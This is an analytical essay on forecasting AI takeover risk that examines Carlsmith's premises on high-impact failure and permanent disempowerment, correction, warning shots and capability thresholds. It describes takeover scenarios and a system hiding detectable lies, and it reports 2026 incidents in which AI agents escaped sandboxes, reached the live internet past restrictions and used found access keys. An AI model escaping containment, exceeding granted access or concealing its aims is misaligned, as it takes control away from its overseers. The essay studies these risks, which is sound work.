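### What counts as permanent disempowerment?

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that the argument would gain most from being clearer about permanent disempowerment, the outcome Carlsmith is trying to predict. Garfinkel still felt "fairly fuzzy" about which outcomes qualify. Some obviously do, such as AI systems killing everyone, or an AI government that imprisons or persecutes people and takes no input from them. He wasn't sure whether Carlsmith mainly had these in mind, or what else would count.

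Carlsmith replied that they were close to the outcomes he thought most typical, but he added a much less violent one, in which nobody persecutes people but they don't get the resources or opportunities to pursue their own ends, especially on the "cosmic scales" he expects would otherwise have been possible. As a more general measure, he said in the same exchange that if things go wrong, humans will have very little influence over the future, weighted by resources, compared with what they could have had.

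Carlsmith's measure of disempowerment compares what humanity controls with what it could have controlled. If people kept the whole Earth and lived better than anyone does today, while AI systems that nobody controls took everything else within reach in space, humanity would control only a tiny fraction of what it might have. That could count as disempowerment even though nobody had lost anything they owned. Because damage normally means losing something people have, or would soon have had, such a future could meet premise 5's standard for lost power with almost no damage.

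Carlsmith qualified this in his other replies to Garfinkel. Garfinkel described a system that cares about human welfare and inequality but won't let anyone switch it off or change it, and compared it to a benign dictator whose one great fault is a determination to stay in power. Carlsmith was inclined to say that humanity would not be disempowered if the typical person had about as much freedom as today, as long as humans were still free to direct "tons of resources" as they wished.

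So Carlsmith cares more about what people can do than about who has final authority, which is a contestable choice. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that someone who lives at another's mercy isn't free, even if the other person never interferes, and they would presumably regard everyone under the benign dictator as powerless. A forecaster who agrees with them should give premise 5 a higher probability than one who agrees with Carlsmith, even if both expect the same future.

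#### "Permanently"

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The date works well enough for damage, because people in 2071 could add up the costs. Permanence is much harder to check. If AI systems had taken control in 2060, people in 2071 could know that they had lost power but not that they would never regain it. Only extinction would make it certain that the loss was permanent.

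The most natural reading of premise 5 is that AI systems must take control by 2070 and people must never regain it. If humans overthrew the systems in 2090, the premise would have been false, even though almost everyone alive in 2070 would have thought it true. Anyone settling a bet in 2070 would therefore have to judge whether people could realistically regain control. That judgment would be easier to agree on if AI systems held all the weapons than if people still had votes, courts and money but rarely got their way.

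#### "Nearly all of humanity"

The premise doesn't require AI systems to take power from everyone. A few hundred people living freely on a remote island would not make it false. But "nearly all" could refer to a count of people or a share of power. Suppose ten executives and the AI systems loyal to them rule the world, and the other eight billion people have no say. Nearly all of humanity has then lost power if we count people, even though humans still hold all of the power.

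Carlsmith evidently means the share. His comparison with chimpanzees is about whether humans as a group have been left out, and he excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which would include the case of the ten executives. In his replies to Garfinkel, he also endorsed something close to the idea that a failure would leave even the most powerful individuals with unusually little influence.

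It is harder to say who belongs to humanity. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future run by "ems", detailed computer emulations of human brains. Garfinkel asked whether ordinary humans in that world would count as permanently and unintentionally disempowered, and he could see a case for either answer. He added that ems could conceivably be made by training a system to imitate a person very well, instead of by copying a brain.

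Carlsmith thought the answer depended first on whether ems are human, and he tended to think that literal emulations are, in the sense that matters for human values having power. If they aren't, he thought it depended on how far people intended the change. Ems might come to hold all the power through a long series of voluntary, mutually beneficial trades, even though most people wouldn't have wanted the result if they had thought it through. He called this "kind of an edge case" for his definitions and said it could matter in practice.

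In an online comment, Carlsmith offered a first attempt at defining "AI takeover" that deals with part of this. His definition covers any scenario in which AIs end up with most of the power or resources, but excludes AIs that descend directly from human minds, such as brain emulations. Hanson's world would therefore not be a takeover. Garfinkel's variant is still unclear, since a system trained to imitate someone might or might not descend "directly" from that person's mind. The definition is also looser than premise 5 in one respect, because "most" of the power could mean 60%, which would leave people with a good deal.

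#### "In aggregate"

AI systems can satisfy premise 5 together, without any one of them ruling the world. Garfinkel asked how gradual this could be. One group of systems might remove a small "unit" of human agency one year, and a different group might remove another the next. Or a particular disaster might disempower humans all at once.

Carlsmith replied that the piecemeal version can happen, but that if it were slow, he would be more hopeful that people would notice and work together to prevent it. He put most weight on two other possibilities. In one, some of the systems gain such a large lead that they can take nearly all the power whatever anyone else does (a "decisive strategic advantage"). In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in many different ways within a fairly short time, for example less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion or a single disaster.

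The words "in aggregate" are needed to cover the second possibility. No one could identify the day on which humanity lost control, and each gain in power might look like an ordinary commercial or political success. The total damage could be enormous, but the description doesn't require it to be.

### Sharing power with systems nobody can correct

Carlsmith mostly assumes that people will refuse to let AI systems keep power they gained through misaligned behaviour, but he briefly drops this assumption near the end of his discussion of correction. Humans might be unable to take the power back, or might decide that trying would do too much harm, for instance because a system controls weapons that would make a long conflict extremely destructive. They could then reach some kind of compromise with the system or confine it to a limited domain, in which case they would share power without losing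 all of it.

Suppose a war with a group of AI systems costs $5 trillion and ends in a truce that leaves them with a third of the world's computing power and some automated factories. Premise 4 is then true, but Premise 5 is false as long as the truce lasts, because people still control most of the world. Even if the truce lasts forever, this future counts as one of the 39 recoverable catastrophes, because "recoverable" here doesn't mean that people regain everything they lost.

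A truce like this might not last. Carlsmith thought that by this stage the situation had "likely become quite dire". Systems with long-term goals that had already seized power once would have reasons to keep expanding and, if they remained in the world, chances to do so. The truce might therefore be a slow form of disempowerment. To classify it, a forecaster would have to estimate how the division of power is likely to change after both sides agree to stop fighting, not just look at how power is divided that day.

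Carlsmith thinks that giving some power to AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be right, but he doesn't want them to force this on people who haven't had time to understand the choice. An agreement that people reached freely and with full knowledge would therefore not count toward premise 5, even if it gave AI systems as much power as the truce did.

### Enormous damage, no lasting power

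In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares and Carlsmith discuss a case that is clearly a costly failure but clearly not permanent human disempowerment. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people, but humans regain control through an extreme effort that includes turning off the whole internet and destroying large numbers of computers.

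This case meets the damage threshold under any reasonable counting rule. The 50 million deaths alone come to $500 trillion at $10 million per life, and to $5 trillion even at $100,000 per life. The damage makes it one of the worst events in history. Yet the system ends up with no lasting power, and the survivors still run the world. A system that stole a few million dollars and got away with it would have gained more lasting power.

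In Soares's own example of a takeover, AI systems build microscopic machines, which spread silently until they are in everyone's bloodstream and then kill all humans at once. The damage is close to zero until that moment. If premise 4 referred only to damage that happens before the takeover, it would not cover this scenario or any other sudden extinction.

Carlsmith's wording doesn't require the damage to come before the disempowerment, however. Deaths during the takeover are damage caused by the power-seeking, so killing eight billion people passes the threshold no matter how quickly it happens. Carlsmith told Soares that practically every story of existential catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage, and on this reading he is right about all the violent ones. Anyone who thinks of premise 4 as an earlier, smaller disaster that later grows into the one in premise 5 will leave out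 some of the futures that worry people most.

### Great power, little damage

Peaceful takeovers are the main difficulty for that claim. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. He also thinks developers might remove a system's willingness to hurt people but not its other power-seeking tendencies. Such systems might eventually operate in the open, with some human support.

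In the extreme version, which he put to Garfinkel, the AI systems that outgrow human institutions have "their own economy" and go into space much faster than humans do. It's hard to see what financial damage anyone would count in that scenario.

This conflicts with what Carlsmith told Soares, unless "damage" includes the loss of humanity's future. If it does, every permanent disempowerment causes far more than $1 trillion in damage and so meets the threshold. The arithmetic then works, but only because the definition guarantees it. Carlsmith's reasons for the 65% don't help estimate the probability of a takeover that does people no visible harm. A forecaster who imagined the damage from six hurricanes when judging premise 4 would have left out such takeovers, even if the definition included them.

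The threshold is more useful if damage means only losses that people could in principle notice and price, even though it then misses some peaceful takeovers. Counting stolen money as damage reduces the number it misses. Suppose a system runs a company for its owners, earns $2 trillion through honest trade, and then moves the money where they can't reach it. Nobody has been hurt and the customers are happy, but the owners have lost $2 trillion, so the case meets the threshold. A system that gained the same influence by becoming indispensable to every government, without taking any money, would not meet it.

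Writers on "gradual disempowerment" worry about a route that may be even more peaceful. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the idea, describes it as the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. People voluntarily give AI systems more and more power in a vicious cycle, until the systems control the future and a growing share of its resources. This happens even if developers align each system with its user. The commentary adds that humans would probably not survive long afterwards, so terrible damage might follow, but only after people had lost control.

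A version in which every system does what its user wants falls outside Carlsmith's argument, because it involves no misaligned power-seeking. Unlike the quiet takeover, it would stay outside premise 4 even if the threshold were lowered to $1 billion or to zero. Carlsmith's definition of AI takeover does seem to cover it, though, since that definition depends only on where most of the power ends up.

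Many realistic cases would probably fall between the two thresholds. People might willingly hand over the running of banks, power grids and armies to AI systems, one at a time and for good reasons, and some of those systems might then refuse to give back control. That refusal is misaligned power-seeking, but it could do very little damage because the systems would already control almost everything. The more power people hand over beforehand, the less damage a takeover needs to do, so cases that the damage threshold misses in this way should become more common as AI systems do more of the world's work.

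A takeover can be peaceful only if people don't resist, either because they haven't noticed or because they don't object. If they fully understand what is happening and approve, Carlsmith wouldn't call it disempowerment. That leaves takeovers by deception and those in which people agree to each step but would have rejected the result if they had thought it through. How common peaceful disempowerment is overall depends on whether the second kind counts, an "edge case" that Carlsmith left open when he discussed *The Age of Em*. Someone who counts it could reasonably think that multiplying premises 4 and 5 misses a lot, while someone who doesn't can agree with Carlsmith that it misses very little.

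## Where are failed attempts, corrected incidents and warning shots counted?

Takeovers are the extreme cases of misaligned power-seeking. If AI systems seek power, they will probably fail more often than they succeed, and people will stop many of them early. Premises 4 and 5 don't mention these lesser cases, but a forecaster still has to decide which premise they count against. A corrected failure counts against premise 4 if it did little damage before people corrected it, and against premise 5 if it did a lot.

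### The sorting rule

Whether premise 4 is true in a given future depends on the total damage from misaligned power-seeking. If the total stays below the threshold, premise 4 is false, no matter how many attempts people had to stop. If the total passes the threshold but people don't permanently lose control, premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false.

The rule applies to whole futures, so one small incident doesn't determine whether premise 4 is true. Suppose an AI system steals $5 billion in 2031 and investigators shut it down within a week. Another system might still do $3 trillion of damage in 2045, which would make premise 4 true. Because such a disaster could come late in the period, nobody can be sure premise 4 is false until 2070.

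A failed attempt can also be high-impact, because premise 4 only requires that systems seek power, not that they get it. If an AI system started a war to seize a country and lost, the war could still easily do more than $1 trillion of damage. Quietly taking over a small bank would not be enough on its own to make premise 4 true, even though the attempt succeeded. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale, since a system may lack computing power, money or secrecy, or may face other AI systems that people use for defence.

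Some failed attempts involve no correction. A system might try to copy itself to another computer, hit an error and stop without anyone reading the log, so nobody corrects it or learns from it. People might also correct a program by restarting it without finding out why it behaved oddly, or learn a great deal from a system they can't stop. If the damage is small, all of these cases count the same way for premise 4, though some leave people much better prepared for the next incident than others.

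### Four cases under three thresholds

The table applies the rule to four cases, assuming in each that nothing larger follows.

| Case | Threshold of $1 billion | Threshold of $1 trillion | Threshold of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People block an attempt at once | Premise 4 false | Premise 4 false | Premise 4 false |
| A system steals $50 billion and people later recover it | Premise 4 true, premise 5 false | Premise 4 false | Premise 4 false |
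| A system copies itself and people never remove all the copies | Probably premise 4 true, premise 5 false | Premise 4 false, unless the copies do far more damage | Premise 4 false, unless the copies do far more damage |
| An attack kills 50 million people before others contain it | Premise 4 true, premise 5 false | Premise 4 true, premise 5 false | Premise 4 true, premise 5 false, if each death counts as more than about $1 million |

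Carlsmith's example of an easy correction fits the first row. A lab notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. The attempt does almost no damage, so it would satisfy premise 4 only if the threshold were close to zero.

The theft should count as $50 billion of damage even if the victims recover every dollar, so premise 4 is true at the lowest threshold and false at the other two. Recovering the money is a correction, and premise 5 already accounts for corrections that come after the threshold. Subtracting the money at premise 4 as well would count the same success twice. It would also make a huge theft look minor whenever the police recovered everything, because the final loss may then be only the cost of the investigation, which could be less than $1 billion.

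Carlsmith's example of a hard correction is the self-copying system, which has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world. People can't find them all, and they haven't corrected the failure, because the system keeps some of the power it took. Premise 5 is still false as long as people run the world, even if nobody has fixed the problem.

The damage the copies do depends mostly on what they do next, and partly on whether the cost of removing them counts. If they sit idle, the total might be a few billion dollars, but it's also hardest then to believe that nothing larger will follow. Unlike a blocked attempt, this one isn't over, and copies that survive until 2050 may have far more automated factories, weapons and computers to take over.

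The attack in the last row is the one Carlsmith imagined in his exchange with Soares. At $1 million per life, the deaths alone come to $50 trillion. A forecaster who used a much lower value per life would have to add the cost of the financial crash and the destroyed computers, and the total might still be below the highest threshold.

Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $1 trillion therefore reclassifies the theft and probably the self-copying system, but not the blocked attempt or the attack. None of the four ends in disempowerment, so none adds to P(D) at any threshold.

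### Correction counts in both premises

Carlsmith uses "correction" for cases where people notice that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. His definition doesn't depend on how much damage the system does, so it includes both a lab shutting down a system within seconds and a government regaining control after a year of fighting.

His discussion of correction starts with weak systems, which are easier to stop. They are also more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. He therefore expects people to see and correct many small failures first, including some that developers deliberately provoke in contained tests. He finds it plausible that deployed systems will then cause a series of failures that get worse but remain contained.

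He doesn't say where in this series the damage passes $1 trillion, but he has to divide the series in two to assign probabilities. One of his reasons for thinking that premise 4 may be false is that people may respond adequately to early warning shots. One for premise 5 is the chance that the world "gets its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage. Both reasons describe the same human ability to respond, at an earlier and a later stage.

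The worked example with 100 futures shows how this division depends on the threshold. Suppose that in 10 futures no AI system seeks power on a serious scale. In the other 90, a failure begins that would grow into disempowerment if nobody stopped it. In 25 of those, people stop it before it does $1 trillion of damage, in 39 they stop it after that point, and in 26 they never stop it. The split of 35 futures into 10 and 25 is invented, but the 35, 39 and 26 follow from Carlsmith's probabilities.

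| Threshold | Corrections that make premise 4 false | Corrections that make premise 5 false | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| So low that all 90 failures pass it | 0 | 64 | 26 |
| $1 trillion | 25 | 39 | 26 |
| So high that only disempowerment passes it | 64 | 0 | 26 |

People succeed in 64 futures whatever the threshold. Those successes all lower the probability of premise 5 if the threshold is very low, and of premise 4 if it is very high.

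This helps explain some differences between forecasters. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and an anonymous software engineer were both fairly optimistic about correction, but this lowered Aschenbrenner's estimate for premise 5 and the engineer's estimate for premise 4. Comparing their estimates for only one of these premises would make them seem to disagree far more than they did about whether people would keep control.

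### Counting the same optimism twice, or not at all

Forecasters can consider correction at both premises, provided that each estimate covers a different stage. Premise 4 should reflect corrections that come before the threshold, and premise 5 those that come after it. A forecaster with one general opinion about how well people stop AI failures can easily get this wrong.

Suppose a forecaster agrees with every number in the $1 trillion row. She thinks a failure begins in 90 of 100 futures and people stop it in 64 of those 90, or 71%. That leaves 26 futures, so she gives premise 4 a probability of 26%. At premise 5, she takes off another 71% because people are good at stopping failures, though she already counted this at premise 4. Her probability of disempowerment comes out at about 7.5%, when she actually believes it is 26%. Multiplying by the probabilities of the other four premises gives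 1.5%, less than a third of Carlsmith's 5.1%.

The 71% she used at premise 4 included late corrections as well as early ones, so she had none left to count at premise 5. At premise 4, she should have counted only the futures in which people stop a failure before it does $1 trillion of damage, which is 25 out of 90, or 28%. That would have left 65 futures for premise 5, where she should have counted those in which people stop the failure after it has done that much damage, which is 39 out of 65, or 60%.

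The opposite mistake is to leave correction out of both premises. At premise 4, a forecaster might decide that correction belongs later in the argument, because it seems to be what keeps a disaster from becoming permanent, and so give the premise a probability of 90%. At premise 5, he reads that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, concludes that correction must have failed, and stops considering it. In the extreme case he gives premise 5 a probability of 100%, and his total after all six premises is about 18%.

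Carlsmith's first stated reason for doubting premise 4 comes from his report's section on correction. The report's layout may obscure this, because correction has its own section after the one on deployment. A reader could reasonably take the deployment section to be about premise 4 and the correction section to be about premise 5.

A simple check is to write down when the imagined correction happens and how much damage the system has done by then. For example, "Regulators would step in after the first $10 billion theft" is a reason to lower the probability of premise 4 at Carlsmith's threshold, or of premise 5 if the threshold were $1 billion. "Regulators would step in" is too vague to help with either premise.

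### What counts as a warning shot?

People use "warning shot" for failures on both sides of the damage threshold. Carlsmith uses it for misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak but still strategically aware systems. His examples include lying to humans, breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorised access to resources, none of which has to cause any harm.

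He does require some sophistication from the system, and says in a footnote that the language model GPT-3 giving false information wouldn't qualify. Only a system that can tell a test from real use could produce the failures that worry him most, such as behaving well in tests while planning to seek power later. Such warnings might therefore come fairly late, leaving less time to act on them.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares uses "warning shots" for much larger events. He writes of "trillion-dollar warning shots" and calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. An AI failure of that size would already have made premise 4 true, so the response to it could affect only premise 5.

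Other researchers fall in between. Some count an incident as a warning shot only if someone dies or a company loses millions, because they think only real harm will get the attention of people who have ignored earlier evidence. Others include a problem that developers catch during training, as long as it could persuade experts that the danger is real.

So two people can agree that "there will be warning shots before a catastrophe" while one means a strange laboratory result and the other means a disaster larger than Chernobyl. The first should consider how people would respond to the warning shots when estimating premise 4, and the second when estimating premise 5. Soares, who thinks that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, could accept that there will be many warning shots in Carlsmith's sense and still expect hardly any in his own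 sense.

A small failure can also look more corrected than it is. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who punishes a system for lying. The system may learn not to tell lies that people would detect, which removes the visible behaviour but not the objective behind it. Under his definition, people have still corrected the incident, because the system didn't achieve its objective.

For the same reason, a fall in the number of warning shots isn't necessarily good news. As systems become more capable, they get better at predicting which attempts people would catch. Carlsmith adds that an AI system may learn why power is useful at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught, in which case the period of clumsy, obvious attempts could be very short or never happen. A forecaster who saw ten corrected incidents one year and two the next couldn't tell from the count alone whether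 developers had improved alignment or systems had become better at hiding their behaviour.

### Incidents in 2026

Developers reported several incidents in 2026 that resemble Carlsmith's warning shots. In July, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests. The company had accidentally given these models an internet connection, so they hadn't escaped from anything. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, while testers had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

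OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned run stayed on hold while it studied smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new procedure in which automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they must pause the run.

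Another failure followed on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further for weaknesses.

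The wider pause was OpenAI's second halt in three months. It came hours after the company disclosed that it was also reviewing incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that gave access to government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

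None of these incidents did close to $1 trillion of damage, and probably none reached $1 billion. OpenAI's lost time shouldn't count as damage, because delayed products are a forgone benefit, not a direct cost of containment. These events therefore count as blocked attempts at every threshold in the table of cases, and they don't settle premise 4.

It's less clear that all of the incidents were misaligned power-seeking. Internet access and access keys are modest forms of power, so an agent that obtains them against its designers' intentions fits the definition fairly well. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to people. It may have used a live connection only because that helped it finish a search task. But if it didn't recognize that the live internet was off limits, the failure would be closer to incompetence. Posting public information on another website is an even weaker case, since it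 is hard to see what power the agent gained. In Anthropic's case, people provided the connection by mistake, so only what the models did with it is attributable to them.

When Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of 65%, he had already assumed "a good number of warning shots" before any high-impact failure, so the fact that some have now happened shouldn't by itself move that estimate much in either direction. He was uncertain whether people would respond to them adequately. The incidents are more direct evidence about premise 3, because he regards warning shots as evidence of how well developers' methods for aligning their systems work.

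The record of responses so far is mixed. OpenAI stopped both times, to its own disadvantage, as an optimist would have hoped. Yet the September agent reached the internet only weeks after the company had strengthened its research environments in August. OpenAI said that its case for the system's safety had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The August work may have closed some routes without removing the tendency to look for others, just as punishing a system for the lies people detect may not remove its tendency to lie.

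### Why failures before deployment fall outside premise 4

Premise 4 is about "deployed" APS systems. Carlsmith considers a system deployed once it leaves development and testing and gains real influence in the world, even if only through people who follow its advice. The Hugging Face break-in and the September escape happened during testing and training. On a literal reading, neither could have made premise 4 true, even if the damage had been enormous.

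There are good reasons to exclude failures that happen before deployment. Developers usually have more control over a system before they release it, so a failure then is less dangerous, other things being equal. They also provoke bad behaviour on purpose in tests, so if test failures counted, a careful company that ran a thousand difficult tests would seem to have a worse problem than a careless one that ran ten. Lowering the threshold to $1 billion, or even to zero, wouldn't bring these failures into premise 4, because the word "deployed" excludes them.

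A system can do damage outside the laboratory without anyone having released it. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system that people meant to contain breaks out and gains real-world power. His footnote on catastrophes that don't fit the premises includes the unintentional deployment of systems that nobody would have found attractive to release. These cases fail premise 3, so their damage isn't counted under premise 4, even though the word "deployment" suggests it would be.

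When Carlsmith asked Soares which catastrophes the argument misses, Soares said he mostly meant this kind of accident. The 2026 escapes make it look more realistic than it did in 2021. If a system in training escaped and did $2 trillion of damage before its developers shut it down, almost everyone would call that a high-impact failure. A forecaster who excluded it because the system was never deployed would be following the premise's wording at the expense of its purpose. It makes more sense to treat a system as deployed once it has real influence in the world, whether or not anyone intended that.

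Under this reading, the Hugging Face break-in counts as a brief unintentional deployment and doesn't satisfy premise 4 only because it did too little damage. A test failure that stays inside a sandbox is outside the premise altogether.

Use inside a company is a borderline case of deployment, which Carlsmith noted often happens gradually. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. OpenAI calls this limited use a deployment. That seems right because the model was doing real work and not just taking a test, so a sufficiently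 costly failure would have satisfied premise 4.

How to count the government website incidents depends on the same distinction. An agent that gathers information for a customer is deployed by any definition, but one that does so as a training exercise isn't, at least until it affects something outside the exercise. Posting material on the public internet arguably counts as such an effect.

### Making warning shots a separate variable

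Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, also contributed to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith should have made warning shots an explicit variable instead of leaving them inside the premises. A forecaster would then estimate how likely people are to get clear early warnings and act on them, and would estimate premises 4 and 5 separately for futures where they do and where they don't.

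In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith tells Soares that if some underlying factor links several premises, a good version of the argument should make that factor a separate premise. He suggests "general civilizational incompetence" as one such factor. If people are bad at responding to problems, they are likely to mishandle both the early warnings and the later disaster.

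The next table shows how this could work. The totals are Carlsmith's, but the division into two groups is invented.

| Response to early warnings | Futures | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Premise 5, given a high-impact failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People get clear warnings and respond well | 40 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| People respond badly, or get no clear warning | 60 | 51 | 24 | 47% |
| All futures | 100 | 65 | 26 | 40% |

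At the start, the probability that people respond well to early warnings is 40%. But most futures in which they do never have a high-impact failure, so those futures drop out before premise 5. People responded well in only 14 of the 65 futures that remain, or about 22%. Anyone estimating premise 5 should be less confident in people's competence than they were at premise 4, because a trillion-dollar failure is more likely in a world that handled its warnings badly.

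A forecaster who forgot this would keep the original 40% when estimating premise 5. She would weight the lower figure at 40% and the higher one at 60%, which gives about 34% instead of 40%, and her probability of disempowerment would fall from 26% to 22%. This is a subtler way of counting optimism twice, because she has correctly separated early corrections from late ones but hasn't updated on the failure of the early ones. Carlsmith warns of this general problem when he says that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true.

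If warning shots were a separate variable, a forecaster would state her optimism about them once, and it would affect the probabilities of both premises. Two forecasters could also see more easily where they disagree. One might think that people will ignore the warnings, and the other that people will respond but the technical problem is too hard. In Carlsmith's version, both opinions lead to a higher probability for premise 4.

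However, the new variable would need its own threshold. If "warning shot" includes every escape from a sandbox, several have already happened, and the only uncertainty is how people will respond. If it means an incident that kills people or costs billions, one may never happen. If it means a trillion-dollar incident, as it does for Soares, the variable couldn't help with premise 4, because a warning that large would come too late to prevent a high-impact failure.

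It would also be a mistake to multiply the new variable into the argument as a seventh premise, rather than use it to divide the futures into groups and add their probabilities together. Soares points out that if people look "reasonably uncertain" at every step and give each one about even odds, six steps drive the answer towards 1 in 64. A seventh would halve that to 1 in 128, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. In the table, disempowerment also happens in 2 of the 40 futures where people respond well to a warning, so it doesn't require them to ignore one.

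The second group in the table might need dividing further, into cases where people ignore a clear warning and cases where they never get one. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the reviewers, objected that much of the optimism about AI risk rests on warning shots and that there are many ways for suitable ones not to happen. People who ignored a warning could still change their minds after a larger failure, and they would have the earlier incidents to learn from. If there was no warning, the systems may have avoided detection because they were already very capable, so the first visible failure might also be much harder to correct.

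## How likely is a failure that is very costly but still recoverable?

On Carlsmith's numbers, recoverable catastrophe is the most likely of the three outcomes, occurring in 39 of the 100 futures in which premises 1 to 3 are true. Soares thinks it would be rare. It requires AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't, or don't, take permanent control, and he expects AI capabilities to rise so steeply that systems will hardly ever be in that position.

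### Why Soares thinks the range is narrow

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares describes a "capability band" that starts where a system can do a trillion dollars of damage and ends where it can kill everyone. He suspects he sees this band as narrower and harder to hit than Carlsmith does. If the band is that narrow, a system that has just become able to wreck the world's banks is already close to being able to kill everyone, and developers might pass through the band before any failure happens within it.

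One of Soares's reasons is that slightly better thinking can produce much better results. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Adding more children wouldn't help if none of them can write the program. Similarly, a system that works out 90% of how to build microscopic machines doesn't end up with machines that do 90% of the job.

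He also thinks the main obstacle to building such machines is designing them. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, so a system that understood proteins well enough could use ribosomes to make its first parts. It could get money anonymously online and pay people to do laboratory work without meeting them. On this view, a somewhat deeper understanding of biology could make a destructive system lethal, even if it had no factories or army of its own.

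His other reason is that AI might pass a critical level of ability very quickly. A million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might achieve something that a million hours by six-year-olds could not. Soares thinks that if AI researchers spend all their time getting systems from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey, they might then pass the critical level "in a weekend".

Soares's offer to use $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion is consistent with this view. The higher sum narrows the range of systems that could do that much damage but couldn't kill everyone, because it excludes those that could do $2 trillion of damage but not $10 trillion. He made the offer in passing, which suggests that he expected few failures to fall between the two sums.

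Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will there be warning shots?* answers "Maybe". It argues by analogy with human evolution that primates a tenth of the way to becoming human-like didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon, and an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. But a much less capable system might still cause a disaster, for example if a terrorist used it to make a biological weapon. That would be misuse, so it wouldn't make premise 4 true.

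### Carlsmith's replies to Soares and Aschenbrenner

Carlsmith doubted that the example of microscopic machines proved a general point about thinking. He replied that flying is sharply different from not flying, yet the aeroplanes of 1903 flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. A system that could almost build microscopic machines might still do impressive things with the abilities it had.

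Soares agreed that such a system could do "a lot of cool things", but said that it couldn't do 90% of saving the world. This argument is stronger for saving the world than for causing damage, because saving the world may be all or nothing, while a disaster can kill a thousand people or a hundred million. If a half-finished design for a protein factory is good enough to make a new poison or virus, the system that produced it could fall within the range that Soares thinks is very hard to hit.

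Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. He thought it plausible that a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would think so much better that developers would quickly cross a large gap in ability. A commenter on the exchange objected that someone with a million hours of a six-year-old's time could spend 200,000 of them, about 23 years, letting the child grow up and train as an engineer, which would leave 800,000 hours of skilled work. Weak systems might likewise improve themselves slowly and do a good deal of damage on the way.

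Carlsmith considered raising his probability for premise 5 in response to the argument, because a narrow range would mean that more of the futures that pass the threshold end in disempowerment.

Carlsmith also used a version of the argument in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's review questions, Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening failure after which people shut down the rogue system, ban others like it, and use narrower AI tools to work on alignment. Carlsmith replied that for this to happen, a system would have to be able to scare governments into halting a very profitable industry worldwide, yet be unable to disempower people. He thought this "might be a narrow band".

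This range starts at a higher level of damage than the one Soares described. AI systems that steal $1.5 trillion over several years would pass the damage threshold but might not frighten governments into a worldwide ban. Carlsmith can therefore consistently think failures on the scale Aschenbrenner needs are unlikely while giving recoverable catastrophe a 39% probability. Carlsmith gave Soares his own example, an attack that kills 50 million people before others contain it. Soares accepted that such an attack might change people's attitudes, but predicted that it wouldn't happen because the range of capability was too narrow.

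### Why the range might be wide

Soares's range concerns what a single system can do, while premise 4 is about the combined damage from all systems. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that he doesn't expect people to correct every small grab for power. If a system copies itself onto the internet and quietly makes money there, or persuades a company to do what it wants, it may become just one of the many problems the world is dealing with. The combined losses could reach a trillion dollars years before any system could threaten everyone, even if Soares is right about how quickly each system becomes dangerous.

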